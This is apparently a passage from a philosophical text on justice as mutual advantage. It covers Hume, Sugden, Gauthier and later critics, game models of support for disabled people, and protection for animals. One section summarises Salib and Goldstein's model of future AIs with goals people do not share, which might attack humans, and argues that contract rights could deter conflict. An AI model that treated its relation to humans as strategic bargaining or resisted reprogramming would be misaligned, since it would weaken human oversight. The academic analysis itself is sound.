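Sugden's account handles the knave better than Hobbes or Gauthier did. If people expect officers to feed their prisoners and would resent an officer who didn't, an officer who sells the rations is breaking an obligation even if nobody finds out. He may still have no self-interested reason to stop, but Sugden doesn't need to give him one. Sugden also notes that Hume thought large societies need governments to enforce the rules of justice.

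The account has more trouble with bad rules. If one of the hundred prisoners in the heated cages turns down his dial, the others are slightly cooler now but hotter in the round that follows. They lose overall, so they have grounds to resent him. By Sugden's reasoning, they would all come to feel a duty to set their dials to 99. Hume's definition of a convention would exclude this rule, because it requires a convention to make everyone better off than they would be with no rule at all. Sugden thinks this condition helps explain how rules begin, but not why they feel binding once people follow them.

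That is plausible as psychology, since people often do feel bound by harmful customs. But if this feeling is all that an obligation is, the prisoners can know they have an obligation without knowing whether to keep it, and they would be much better off without it.

On Sugden's account, not every enforced rule is an obligation. When the ten officers' killings provoked the enemy, an officer who spared a prisoner did his colleagues a favour, so they had little to resent even while they punished him. If the killings instead frightened nearby towns into paying the company, his mercy would cost his colleagues money, and they might sincerely resent it. The prisoner may never have expected anyone to spare him, in which case killing him would not disappoint any expectation he had.

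Sugden doesn't conclude that the officers may do as they like with him. Hume recognised obligations of humanity as well as of justice. Obligations of humanity come directly from sympathy with someone in misery and need no rule or expectation of return. An officer who feeds his prisoners out of sympathy has a moral reason in the ordinary sense, and he would still have it if the enemy held none of his men.

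## What is owed to those who can neither repay nor retaliate?

Most of the prisoners discussed so far had some protection besides sympathy. Either their army could retaliate, or their captor feared what other captains would do. Hume also considered beings without such protection.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among human beings, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. He concluded that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and that they could own nothing and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

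Hume thought people need rules of justice only in certain circumstances. If everyone had unlimited goods or were perfectly generous, rules about property would be pointless. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, points out that the passage about the weaker creatures adds another condition, a rough equality of power. In the armies' game, the creatures would be an army that can do no harm, so their captors' h would be 0 and g ≤ δh could never hold.

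Hume's own example is animals, but he also wrote that Europeans had been "tempted to imagine" that they stood in this relation to the native peoples of America, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. As Sugden notes, Hume didn't explain why this treatment was unjust as well as inhumane. Perhaps he thought the Europeans were wrong about how weak the native peoples were.

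It is less clear what Hume would have said about people with severe disabilities. According to Zagorac, Martha Nussbaum thinks Hume's conditions exclude them, while Simon Hope argues that by writing of a "species" Hume meant to exclude only non-humans. Hope may be right about what Hume meant, but if the argument depends on power, it is hard to see how it could exclude only other species, since some humans can't make anyone feel their resentment either.

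Gauthier accepted this consequence. In *Morals by Agreement*, he wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Peter Vallentyne, summarising the theory, adds children and future generations, because they offer able adults nothing those adults couldn't get without them. Gauthier knew that many readers would object. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes his advice to trust "theory rather than intuition".

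### The vulnerability objection

Gauthier's theory is a version of justice as mutual advantage, the view that justice consists of rules that each party gains by following, given that others follow them. Theorists call the extra benefit from following such rules the cooperative surplus. *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* (Swedish for "justice as mutual advantage"; Eriksson 2024) illustrates the idea with five people who start a tomato garden and grow far more together than they could separately. A stranger who did none of the work can ask for some tomatoes but can't reasonably complain of injustice if they get none.

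The vulnerability objection is that if only contributors have a claim on the surplus, people who are too ill or disabled to contribute have none. Many people think justice matters most in these cases, so critics conclude that a theory with this result isn't a theory of justice. *Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis 2005) discusses the same complaint as the "outlier problem".

Whether a person is vulnerable in this sense depends on whether including them leaves the others better or worse off. Dependence on other people's work isn't enough, since nearly everyone depends on it. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, adds that a person can contribute either by producing something or by refraining from harm. For example, two musicians living next door to each other contribute by not practising at the same time. Someone who can't disturb the neighbours can't offer this restraint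 in exchange for theirs.

The objection has little force when people are only temporarily helpless. Under justice as mutual advantage, people keep their rights while they sleep, because they will wake up and because their neighbours want to sleep safely too. People who fall ill after buying insurance don't have to rely on charity, because the rules require insurers to keep their contracts. The hard case is someone who will never contribute as much as they need.

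In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) replies that critics have assumed a Contribution Requirement, under which only people who can and do contribute may share in the surplus. Under justice as mutual advantage, people who obey the rules can expect benefits, and people who break them can expect to lose them. Neither provision covers people who are unable either to obey or to break the rules. The theory therefore leaves open whether to include them, and Vanderschraaf tries to show that self-interested people could include them.

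### The Provider-Recipient game

Vanderschraaf uses a repeated game in which members of a community meet in pairs, with a new partner each round. Members are sometimes active and sometimes inactive, and roles are assigned at random. An active member may be a provider, who produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the partner, or an active recipient, who can accept the offer or destroy the whole good. An inactive member can neither produce a good nor destroy one, and receives whatever the provider chooses to give.

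A provider who faces an active recipient is in the position of the proposer in an ultimatum game. An inactive recipient cannot reject the offer, so a selfish provider would keep everything. Economists call this a dictator game.

To protect inactive members, the community distinguishes guilty people from innocent ones. A person is guilty if they have ever offered less than half of the good to an innocent partner. Everyone else is innocent. All members then follow these rules:

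| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| A provider meets an innocent partner, active or inactive | Offer half |
| A provider meets a guilty partner | Offer nothing |
| An innocent provider makes an offer to an active recipient | Accept it |
| A guilty provider makes an offer to an active recipient | Reject it, however generous it is |

Suppose a provider keeps the whole good when paired with an inactive partner. The partner can't respond, but the provider is now guilty. Later providers will offer the guilty person nothing, and active recipients will destroy whatever that person produces. As with the reputations of the mercenary captains, people other than the victim carry out the punishment. Inactive members make no offers and so can't become guilty, which means that someone who is inactive for life receives half the good from every provider they meet.

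The punishment has two weaknesses. Guilty providers can still keep everything when their partner is inactive, and a recipient who destroys a good worth 10 after a guilty provider has offered half gives up 5. As Eriksson describes the game, guilt depends only on the offers people make, so a recipient who accepted would remain innocent. A selfish recipient would refuse only if there were some further penalty for accepting.

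If members are inactive often enough, they all do better sharing equally with everyone than sharing with no one or only with active recipients. They give something up as providers but receive help when they are inactive themselves. Vanderschraaf considers the member with the most to lose from sharing with inactive recipients, one who meets only such recipients when acting as a provider. Eriksson reports that even this member does better under equal sharing with everyone if inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

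One simple calculation gives this figure. Suppose that a share x of the good is worth √x to the person who gets it, so that the first half is worth more than the second. We can ignore rounds in which the member is an active recipient, since both rules give the same result then. If everyone shares equally with everyone, the member gets half the good in every remaining round, which is worth √½, or 0.7071. If providers share only with active recipients, the member gets the whole good, worth 1, as a provider, and nothing when inactive. With a fraction i of these rounds spent inactive, the average is 1 − i. Equal sharing is therefore better if

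0.7071 > 1 − i, or equivalently i > 0.2929.

If the second half of the good were worth as much as the first, the member would have to be inactive more than half the time.

The 0.2929 threshold is how often a provider must be inactive to gain from a rule that protects inactive people. It doesn't measure how many permanently inactive members a community would support. Someone who is always inactive gains from the rule, but the others may not gain by applying it to them.

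### One member who cannot give

In a version of Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, his model of the workers' collections for a sick colleague, a group has ten members, and one of them, chosen at random, falls sick each round. Nine of the members, when healthy, can each give up 1 unit of payoff to provide the sick member with 3. The tenth falls sick as often as the others but can never give.

An able member is sick in one round out of ten and then receives gifts worth 24 in total from the other eight able members, an average of 2.4 a round. If the group includes the tenth member, the able member gives 1 in each of the other nine rounds, an average of 0.9 a round. If the group excludes the tenth, the able member gives in only eight rounds out of ten, an average of 0.8.

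| Average per round | Tenth included | Tenth excluded |
|---|---|---|
| An able member receives | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| An able member gives | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| An able member's net gain | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| The tenth member's gain | 2.7 | 0 |
| Total for all ten | 16.2 | 14.4 |

Including the tenth costs each able member 0.1 a round and gives the tenth 2.7.

Suppose the group includes the tenth member. Members in good standing receive help when they are sick. An able member who refuses to give to someone in good standing loses that standing, and regains it by making the next gift the rule requires. The tenth member is always in good standing. Would an able member gain by refusing the tenth just once?

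Refusing saves 1. In the next round, there is one chance in ten that the refuser falls sick, loses 24 and is still in bad standing afterwards. Otherwise someone else is sick, and the refuser gives and returns to good standing. If L is the expected loss, then

L = δ × 0.1 × (24 + L), so L = 2.4δ/(1 − 0.1δ).

Refusing brings no net gain if L is at least 1, which means δ ≥ 0.4. With the discount factor of 0.72 used for the armies, someone who refuses saves 1 and loses about 1.9. Nine selfish people can therefore keep helping someone who will never help them.

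As in the donation game, the punishers keep what they would have given up by helping and stay in good standing, so punishing is in their interest, unlike the recipient who has to destroy a good.

The result depends on how many people need support. If the group still has ten members but more of them are permanently unable to give, the figures change quickly:

| Members unable to give | Able member's average if they are included | Able member's average if they are excluded | Lowest δ at which inclusion is stable |
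|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | none below 1 |

At a discount factor of 0.72, the group could support four members who can neither repay nor retaliate, but not five. With six, the able members would gain nothing from a scheme that included everyone, so they would have no selfish reason to keep it going.

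### Would the able members include the tenth?

Vanderschraaf and Eriksson can both accept these numbers. Vanderschraaf is right that inclusion is possible. Everyone gets 0 without a scheme, so a scheme that gives each able member 1.5 and the tenth member 2.7 is better for all ten, and no able member gains by being the only one to exclude the tenth.

Eriksson objects that inclusion has been compared with the wrong alternatives. Able members would do better by sharing with everyone except those who are permanently unable to contribute, even though sharing with everyone may be better than sharing with nobody or only with people who are currently active. They would keep all their insurance against temporary illness and get 1.6 instead of 1.5, so it is unclear why self-interested people choosing the rules would punish one another for excluding those who can never contribute.

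A defender could answer that both schemes are mutually advantageous, since each is better than nothing for the people who sustain it, and that Eriksson's argument concerns only which scheme people are likely to choose. Eriksson considers this reply and thinks it fits badly with a theory that assumes people are rational egoists, because choosing 1.5 when 1.6 is available requires a motive other than self-interest, such as altruism.

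She seems right about what such people would choose if they discussed it. Any member who stops helping the tenth alone loses by it, but if all nine agreed that refusing the tenth would no longer affect anyone's standing, each would gain 0.1. The hundred prisoners in the heated cages could likewise escape the heat by acting together, but the nine's agreement would be terrible for the tenth, who had no part in it. If the nine never have that discussion, an inclusive rule they inherited could last indefinitely, just as a cruel one could.

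Selfish members might still include the tenth for other reasons, such as ignorance. If they couldn't tell who was permanently unable to give, they might have to help everyone or nobody, and the 1.5 from helping everyone is much better than the 0 from helping nobody. In her 2024 article, Eriksson replies that severe illness and disability are often easy to observe.

Another reason is the cost of keeping people out. Excluding the tenth member saves the nine able members 0.9 a round in total, so they should help everyone if checking who is entitled to help costs more than that. But as Eriksson points out, many public services exist specifically for people with severe disabilities. Abolishing one would save money without requiring anyone to check who was eligible for the rest.

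Members may also want insurance against becoming permanently disabled. Suppose a member thinks there is a chance s of becoming the one who can never give. Inclusion is then worth 1.5(1 − s) + 2.7s, and exclusion is worth 1.6(1 − s), so inclusion is better if s is above about 3.6 per cent. This is a good selfish argument for a scheme that covers accidents later in life, but it gives able adults no reason to cover someone disabled from birth, because they already know they were not born disabled.

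Eriksson also accuses Vanderschraaf of bringing in a moral assumption. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for starting the bargaining with property rights, which belong to a different theory of justice. But if nothing in the members' interests favours replacing "share only with those who contribute" with "share with everyone who contributes if they can", that change also rests on a moral assumption.

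Her criticism matters less if Vanderschraaf's aim is to explain why people share with the vulnerable, and he has described his project as mainly explanatory. Eriksson finds this explanatory aim more promising. For most of human history, people may have gained so much from sharing that it wasn't worth working out who was ill for a month and who was disabled for life. They could then have evolved feelings that favoured helping both, even though this sometimes meant helping someone who could never repay them. That might explain why people care about the tenth member, but it wouldn't give nine egoists a reason to go on helping if they know who the tenth is.

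### Can everyone count as a contributor?

Perhaps the tenth member contributes something after all, and in the model it needn't be much. If the tenth could give each able member who is sick something worth 1, a third of the usual gift, the others would get 1.6 whether they included or excluded the tenth. If the gift were worth more than 1, they would be better off including the tenth.

Many people with disabilities contribute far more than this. The physicist Stephen Hawking was severely disabled and did outstanding work. Society also affects who can contribute, since someone who can't walk may be unable to work in a building with stairs but able to work in one with ramps. Eriksson accepts all this, but notes that selfish people would pay for ramps or rehabilitation only if it benefited them. If an adaptation let the tenth member give normally, each able member would average 1.8 instead of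 the 1.6 available through exclusion. Each would gain 0.2, so the nine together would pay at most 1.8 a round for the adaptation.

A more ambitious strategy is to count as a contribution something that nearly everyone can do. Silvers and Francis have suggested that people with severe disabilities can contribute by trusting others, which increases trust in society. Eriksson doubts that others would value this enough to give anything in return, since people without disabilities can be trusting too. Some disabled people are also not especially trusting.

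She has similar doubts about treating love as a contribution. A mother may value her disabled son's affection more than everything she gives up for him, but this gives her neighbours no reason to pay for his care. Relying on his affection also makes his position precarious. If he has to make her feel loved in order to eat, he can't safely be in a bad mood or ask to be left alone, and he may have nobody after she dies.

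Obeying the law is another candidate. But the able members would trade inclusion for the tenth's obedience only if it were worth more to them than the 0.9 a round they lose by it. Eriksson observes that membership would then depend on one's capacity for extortion. A person too weak to steal or hit anyone would have no claim to support. Two people might still exchange restraint by leaving each other alone, but that wouldn't feed someone who can't work, and a person unable to assault anyone has no restraint to offer.

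### Justice or humanity

Sugden doesn't think the relationship between the tenth member and the others is mutually advantageous. He asks us to imagine mutual aid beginning with pairs of people who help each other, like Hume's two farmers. A person who could give aid would never have made such an arrangement with one who couldn't.

It doesn't follow that the others may abandon the tenth. The nine have created something that protects each of them from disaster, and it would be inhumane to withhold it from someone who can't meet the entry requirement through no fault of their own. Ordinary habits of thought could also lead the nine to include the tenth. People who already accept that everyone except the sick should contribute need only a small step to exempt others who can't.

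Once people expect one another to follow this extended rule, self-interest can help maintain it, and breaking it will seem wrong. Sugden doesn't see why it should matter whether we call the result justice. Hume's distinction concerns the causes of moral feelings, not their strength. A father's duty to care for his children is a duty of humanity in Hume's sense, but it is probably as strict as the duty to repay a debt. The law can also enforce duties of humanity. In eighteenth-century Britain, every parish had to use local property taxes to support its destitute inhabitants and care for pauper children.

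Eriksson thinks it matters whether support is called justice or generosity. Calling a society ungenerous is a much weaker criticism than calling it unjust, and injustice undermines a state's legitimacy in a way that a lack of generosity doesn't. People who can claim support as a matter of justice are also in a stronger position than people who have to appeal to others' kindness.

Zagorac raises a more practical worry about relying on humanity. Hume thought we could feel for anyone, including people in the distant past and characters in plays, but we usually act for those close to us. In Zagorac's words, Hume's humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People could therefore sympathize with the tenth member without helping them pay for food.

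This is a good argument against leaving the tenth to spontaneous kindness, but parish relief was funded by a compulsory tax, so the collector didn't have to wait until each ratepayer felt sorry for a particular orphan. Humanity could be the reason for the rule, while the penalties kept people paying even when they felt no sympathy.

Help depends more on humanity here than it does in a scheme among able members. If one able member refuses another, the victim loses 3 and may well retaliate against the others for letting it happen. If an able member refuses only the tenth, the other eight lose nothing, and they save a little if the refuser falls sick before regaining good standing. Their own interests therefore give them no reason to resent the refusal, so Sugden's kind of obligation would arise only if they sympathised with the tenth.

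### Possible, guaranteed or likely

Van Schoelandt separates three complaints that critics often combine. One is that justice as mutual advantage can't possibly protect the vulnerable. A single working example refutes this, and the Provider-Recipient game and the ten-member group are both such examples.

Others complain that the theory doesn't guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this, and says the theory's defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. In the ten-member group, for example, protection fails if members are too impatient or if too many of them need help. A famine or an epidemic that disabled most of a community would remove the others' reason to share when the need was greatest.

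This seems a serious defect if justice requires equal basic concern for everyone wherever questions of justice arise. An example in which self-interested people show some concern for the vulnerable doesn't meet that standard, even if the example works. The able members don't show equal concern even when they include the tenth, because they help one another in case they need each other later, and nobody will ever need the tenth.

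The remaining objection is that protection is possible but unlikely. Van Schoelandt leaves the question of what makes inclusion more or less likely to further research. Our example suggests that inclusion is more likely when few people need permanent support, members can't easily identify them, and there is a real risk that anyone might become one of them. But when able members know who the tenth is and can change the rules together, self-interest favours exclusion.

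We can infer little about what people should do from a rule's stability, because the calculation behind the threshold of 0.4 leaves out the benefit to the tenth. It includes what each able member gives up, the value of the help that member might lose, and the chance of falling sick. The threshold would be the same if the gift were worth 300 to the tenth or nothing at all. The rule would be exactly as stable if it required each able member to throw 1 into a river whenever the tenth fell sick, or to spend 1 on making the illness worse, as long as the group punished refusal in the same way.

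Reciprocity can therefore sustain a protective rule, but it can't select that rule over a useless or cruel one. This is again the problem of choosing among equilibria, except that the tenth has no bargaining power to influence the choice.

It also makes sense of Vanderschraaf's surprising conclusion that, without the Contribution Requirement, a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some non-human creatures. He concludes that the real danger for the theory is that it may be "too inclusive". If the able members' reasons don't depend on what the protected party can do, the rule could protect almost anything.

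Even a rule that reliably protected the tenth member would face the earlier objection that it gives people the wrong kind of reason to help. Van Schoelandt notes that some critics would still object if the vulnerable received their benefits only because able people owed this to one another. In the ten-member group, an able member's only reason to help the tenth is that the other eight able members will otherwise refuse to help him when he is sick.

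## Can human self-interest protect animals and other non-humans?

The rule that protected the tenth member of the group could protect a horse just as well. But self-interest can sustain such a rule only once people have it, and most animals have no such rule protecting them.

Intensive farming is a hard test for any argument that relies on human self-interest. It confines large numbers of animals closely because this makes meat and eggs cheaper. Few outsiders see the conditions, and most people who buy the products consider them normal.

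### Animals that can repay or retaliate

An animal could give people a reason for restraint, as an enemy army can, by treating them better or worse depending on how they treated it. Biologists disagree about whether animals reciprocate in this way even among themselves.

Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, writes that reciprocity was once considered the main explanation for help between unrelated animals, but most reviews now conclude that it is rare or absent outside our species. He argues that the definition of reciprocity changed more than the evidence did. Researchers came to look for tit for tat in a prisoner's dilemma. Some assumed that an animal must understand the payoffs and keep score, and others counted only favours that the same partner returned within a short time. Blue jays, for example, failed to learn tit for tat in an artificial version of the game, but this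 is weak evidence of what they do in the wild.

On Carter's broader definition, animals reciprocate if they adjust the help they give to the help they get. Cleaner fish eat dead skin off larger fish, called clients, but they can cheat by eating mucus or live tissue. Clients leave or punish cleaners that cheat, and avoid cleaners they have seen cheating others. Cleaners cooperate more when other clients are watching. Even plants, which can't keep track of past exchanges, cut off resources to bacteria that give them nothing in return.

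Whether primates reciprocate seems to depend on how long researchers watch them. *Short-Term Reciprocity in Macaque's Social Decision-Making* notes that free-ranging primates reciprocate in many ways, though rarely with food, but that monkeys had failed to do so in controlled experiments. According to *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay*, some researchers think most apparent reciprocity in animals is mutualism, in which both sides benefit at once.

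Defenders reply that favours balance out over months or years. *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity* describes Japanese macaques that prefer to groom and support the partners that have groomed and supported them most overall. Yet over a year, observers never saw relatives support each other immediately after grooming. The proposed explanation is "emotional bookkeeping", in which animals grow attached to helpful partners without counting favours.

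Some of the best long-term evidence comes from birds. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports on superb starlings in Kenya over 40 breeding seasons. Starlings without a nest of their own often help others raise their chicks, and most switch between breeding and helping during their lives. Of 528 pairs that could have reciprocated, 142 did, with an average of 272 days between help given and help received. After allowing for kinship, the rate of helping was 169 per cent higher in these pairs than in the rest. But Earl and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocating if help went both ways at any time, so this doesn't show that a starling stops helping a partner that doesn't help in return.

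Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023), in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, tested responses to selfishness directly. Ten chimpanzees and two bonobos chose between an option that gave them and a partner one piece of food each and an option that fed only themselves. At first they had no consistent preference. The researchers then rigged the apparatus so that a partner seemed to choose either the generous or the selfish option twice in a row. The apes chose to feed their partner about 75 to 80 per cent of the time after generous choices, but after selfish choices they did so less often than they had at first.

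Four-year-old children took part in a similar game. Twenty of the 24 who met a generous partner were generous in return, and 22 of the 24 who met a selfish partner were selfish. The apes seem to have retaliated less than the children, although the procedures were too different for an exact comparison. Neither generosity nor retaliation changed how much food the choosing ape got.

At least some animals respond to how others treat them, but to protect itself from people, an animal must also make them lose more from cruelty than they gain. A dog may bite an owner who beats it, but it loses that protection if the owner muzzles it.

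A caged hen can't retaliate, but mistreating it may still lose the farmer money. Suppose cages save him 2 per hen each year, while the injuries and disease they cause reduce the value of the eggs by 0.5. He profits from using cages. If the eggs lost 3 in value instead, he would do better to give the hens more room, and no inspector would have to force him, because he would bear the loss himself. This protection works even inside a closed barn, but it covers only suffering that reduces output, and it ends when the hen stops laying. A drug that kept sick hens laying would weaken the protection further.

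### AI systems with something to trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply similar reasoning to future AI systems that match human abilities and pursue goals people don't share. In their model, humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

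Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed wouldn't reliably prevent humans and AIs from attacking each other. Such a right makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it eventually. They instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, with each side gaining 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each side would have gained more than the 5,000 available from a successful attack.

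This comparison ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But with a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is less than 5,000 unless δ is at least 0.9994. That may be less demanding than it sounds, because if the two sides traded every day, it would mean valuing next year about 80 per cent as much as this one. Contract rights could therefore make peace possible, but they wouldn't guarantee it, because mutual attack also remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade.

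This argument applies to AIs because they can harm people, have something to trade and respond to incentives, whether or not they are conscious. Salib and Goldstein contrast this with farm animals, which can suffer but which people legally mistreat on an industrial scale. Protection based on retaliation or trade depends on a being's power rather than its capacity to suffer. A machine that felt nothing could therefore earn rights by being dangerous and useful, while a hen in pain would get a larger cage only if it made her lay enough extra eggs.

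### Agreements among people who care

People also protect animals because they are fond of them or can't bear to see them suffer. A theory based on mutual advantage can include these feelings among the interests that people bring to an agreement.

Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, distinguishes two kinds of moral standing. Beings that can agree to mutual restraint may have primary standing. He knows of one argument that many animals can make such agreements, but sees little convincing evidence for it. Other beings, including infants and animals, could have secondary standing if those who make the agreement decide to include them. People would then owe consideration to the animal itself, though it took no part in the agreement. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that many animals could have enough standing to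 require "decent treatment", though some beings might have more standing than others.

A related idea is "protectorate status", in which people who can defend their own interests also defend beings that can't, as parents do for small children. Suppose a man gains 1 by beating his dog, but each of his twenty neighbours would refuse him favours worth 0.5 if they found out. He would then lose 10, so a chance of discovery above 10 per cent is enough to deter him.

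Human self-interest protects animals well when cruelty benefits one person and upsets many. Intensive farming is different because nearly everyone who buys the products gains a little from it. Suppose a town of 100 people keeps hens in cages, and banning the cages would make each person pay $1 a month more for eggs. A ban would be worth $8 a month to each of ten people who hate the cages and nothing to the others. It would cost the town $100 a month and be worth only $80, so the ten couldn't compensate everyone else for agreeing to it. If the ban were worth $12 to each of them, they could, even though the caged hens would be suffering no more than before.

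Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that many consumers would pay little to prevent animal suffering. Cohen accepts that an animal's advocates may have too little bargaining power to win it any protection. He expects agreements to favour humans, and suggests that people may owe nothing directly to the Gila monster, a venomous lizard. They might still agree not to destroy these lizards needlessly, because the lizards' saliva contains compounds used to treat diabetes.

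Carruthers argues in *The Animals Issue* that human affection for animals can't give them the same standing as small children. As a contractualist, he holds that moral rules are those rational agents would agree to under suitable conditions without relying on their existing moral beliefs. He says these agents would give full standing to infants and senile people because relatives would fight a state that was free to experiment on them. But keeping pets may not be universal, and people are rarely as attached to a pet as to a child. Besides, affection for pets would give standing only to the kinds of animal that people often keep. Some activists have used violence to defend other animals, but Carruthers replies that they act on moral beliefs, which the agents aren't allowed to assume.

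The distress that cruelty causes to animal lovers might still matter. In an earlier book, also called *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers accepted this distress as a reason not to make animals suffer in public, but he denied that it applied to farms and laboratories, because people upset by what happened there could avoid thinking about it.

Boonin-Vail, in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, replies that some people do think about hidden animal suffering and are distressed by it. If the agents choosing the rules don't know whether they will be among those people, they have the same reason to prevent hidden suffering as to prevent public suffering. This argument seems to allow people to ban any private behaviour they dislike, including gay sex. Boonin-Vail answers that the agents would compare the costs, and that losing the chance of sexual fulfilment is far worse than having tomato sauce instead of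 meat sauce. He admits that the theory might still condemn some harmless private behaviour, but regards this as a possible objection to contractualism, not to his conclusion about farms.

A perfectly secret farm would distress nobody. Boonin-Vail thinks the agents would insist on public inspections, because allowing companies such secrecy could harm them in other ways. That is plausible, but people's distress is a poor guide to how animals should live. If the aim is to spare people's feelings, a reassuring picture on the egg box could work as well as larger cages and would be much cheaper.

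### What cruelty reveals about a person

Even people who don't care about animals may be wary of someone who torments an animal. David Tannenbaum, Eric Uhlmann and Daniel Diermeier (2011) asked people to compare two men who had learned that their girlfriends were unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. Participants judged beating the woman the worse act, but thought the man who beat the cat had the worse character.

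One likely reason is that the cat had done nothing to anger him, so the beating suggested a more general willingness to cause pain. The participants were judging men in a story, so we don't know how they would treat such a person in real life. But if people do avoid those who seem cruel, then cruelty to animals can hurt a person's own interests even when nobody objects for the animal's sake. If a mercenary captain burned a cat in the town square, other captains might refuse to trust him with prisoners. This incentive could protect strays and other animals that nobody is fond of.

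Carruthers uses the same connection to explain why cruelty to animals is wrong. He imagines an astronaut, Astrid, who leaves Earth forever with a cat and no radio. She gets bored and uses the cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out and be upset, but most people would still think she acted wrongly. Carruthers says the act is wrong because it shows that she is cruel, and that cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to hurt other people.

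Carruthers thinks we sometimes judge people in the same way when no animal is involved. In one of his examples, a doctor at a medical conference sees a man collapse in the hotel bar and goes on sipping her martini. Dozens of other doctors are there to help, so her inaction does no harm, but it shows that she is callous. He argues that rational agents would want people to develop sympathy, because in an emergency there is often no time to work out what the rules require.

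Astrid's case also shows how this argument differs from one about reputation. Her act may be wrong because of her character, but she has no selfish reason to spare the cat, since she will never need anyone's trust again.

Both arguments work only if cruelty to animals is evidence of how someone will treat people. An officer of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals told Carruthers that the charity had a great deal of evidence for this link. Carruthers suspects that the link depends on culture. Western families treat pets almost as relatives and teach children to be kind by telling them not to hurt the cat. In a society without these customs, he says, someone might slowly strangle a dog because people there believe it improves the meat, and this wouldn't show that the person was cruel.

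A practice that almost everyone takes part in also reveals little about any one of them. Suppose one person in ten is callous towards other people, and consider three kinds of behaviour, with invented figures for how common they are:

| Behaviour | Callous people who do it | Other people who do it | Chance that someone who does it is callous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning a cat | 1% | 0.01% | 92% |
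| Kicking a dog in the street | 20% | 2% | 53% |
| Buying intensively farmed meat | 98% | 94% | 10% |

Someone who learns that a neighbour buys this meat has almost no reason to think worse of them, even if the purchases cause more suffering than a kick would. Refusing to buy it is more informative, since someone who refuses has only about a 4 per cent chance of being callous. Reputation might therefore reward a few people for giving up the meat without pressuring the majority.

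The pressure would grow if more people gave up the meat. If callous people kept buying it at the same rate but only 30 per cent of other people still did, the chance that a buyer was callous would rise to 27 per cent. So reputation could speed up a change in customs that had already begun for some other reason.

Boonin-Vail thinks that Carruthers's argument about character already condemns intensive farming. In his book, Carruthers said that people who work on these farms aren't cruel, because earning a living is a serious motive. Boonin-Vail objects that they can usually find similar work elsewhere. He adds that customers have no such excuse, since they choose meat lasagne over vegetable lasagne for a little extra pleasure. He argues that being unable to watch the animals suffer doesn't make customers sympathetic, any more than squeamishness makes a man sympathetic if he hires someone to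 kill his wife because he can't do it himself.

Boonin-Vail seems right that buying the meat can show indifference to animals. But most customers grew up thinking of it as ordinary food, so their indifference is weak evidence of how they would treat a person, and Carruthers's argument depends on such evidence. Boonin-Vail could reply that rational agents needn't accept existing customs and could agree to raise children to see such purchases as callous. On Carruthers's theory, though, they would have a reason to do this only if it made people kinder to one another, which it might, but the lasagne case doesn't show that it would.

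### Choosing rules without knowing one's species

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own sex, race, talents or social position. Any of them might turn out to be poor or weak, so they would have a selfish reason to protect people who are. Mark Rowlands argues that the veil should also hide their species, because being born human is as undeserved as being born rich. The people choosing are still rational, but they don't know whether they will be once the veil is lifted.

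This makes a great difference to the town with 100 people and 200 caged hens. Suppose that banning the cages costs each person 1 and spares each hen suffering as bad as a loss of 3. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 300 can expect to gain 2 from the ban as a possible hen and lose 0.33 as a possible person, so they would choose the ban even if nobody in the town cared about hens. We would need some way of comparing a hen's suffering with a person's egg bill, but the result no longer depends on whether the hens can retaliate, whether anyone is fond of them, whether the barn is closed, or whether the practice is popular.

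Carruthers has two replies to Tom Regan's version of this proposal. The first is that Rawls's veil hides only features that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, such as race and sex. People don't agree that species is irrelevant, and Carruthers guesses that a clear majority think it can justify treating a dog differently from a human.

This is a weak reply on its own, since a majority in some past societies would have said the same about race. Carruthers's other reply is stronger. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, the people choosing the rules know who they are and look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A rule that favours men fails because women would veto it, which explains why sex is irrelevant without assuming it. But no animal can veto a rule that favours humans, and some people would veto a rule that gave animals standing because it would burden them.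 Carruthers also rejects appointing some of these people to represent animals, as a lawyer might represent a pet in a dispute over a will, because nobody would have a reason to appoint them unless they already believed that animals deserved protection.

Scanlon's version excludes animals because they can't take part. Infants can't veto a rule either, but Carruthers includes them because people love them. Protection for animals again depends on whether enough people are sufficiently attached to them.

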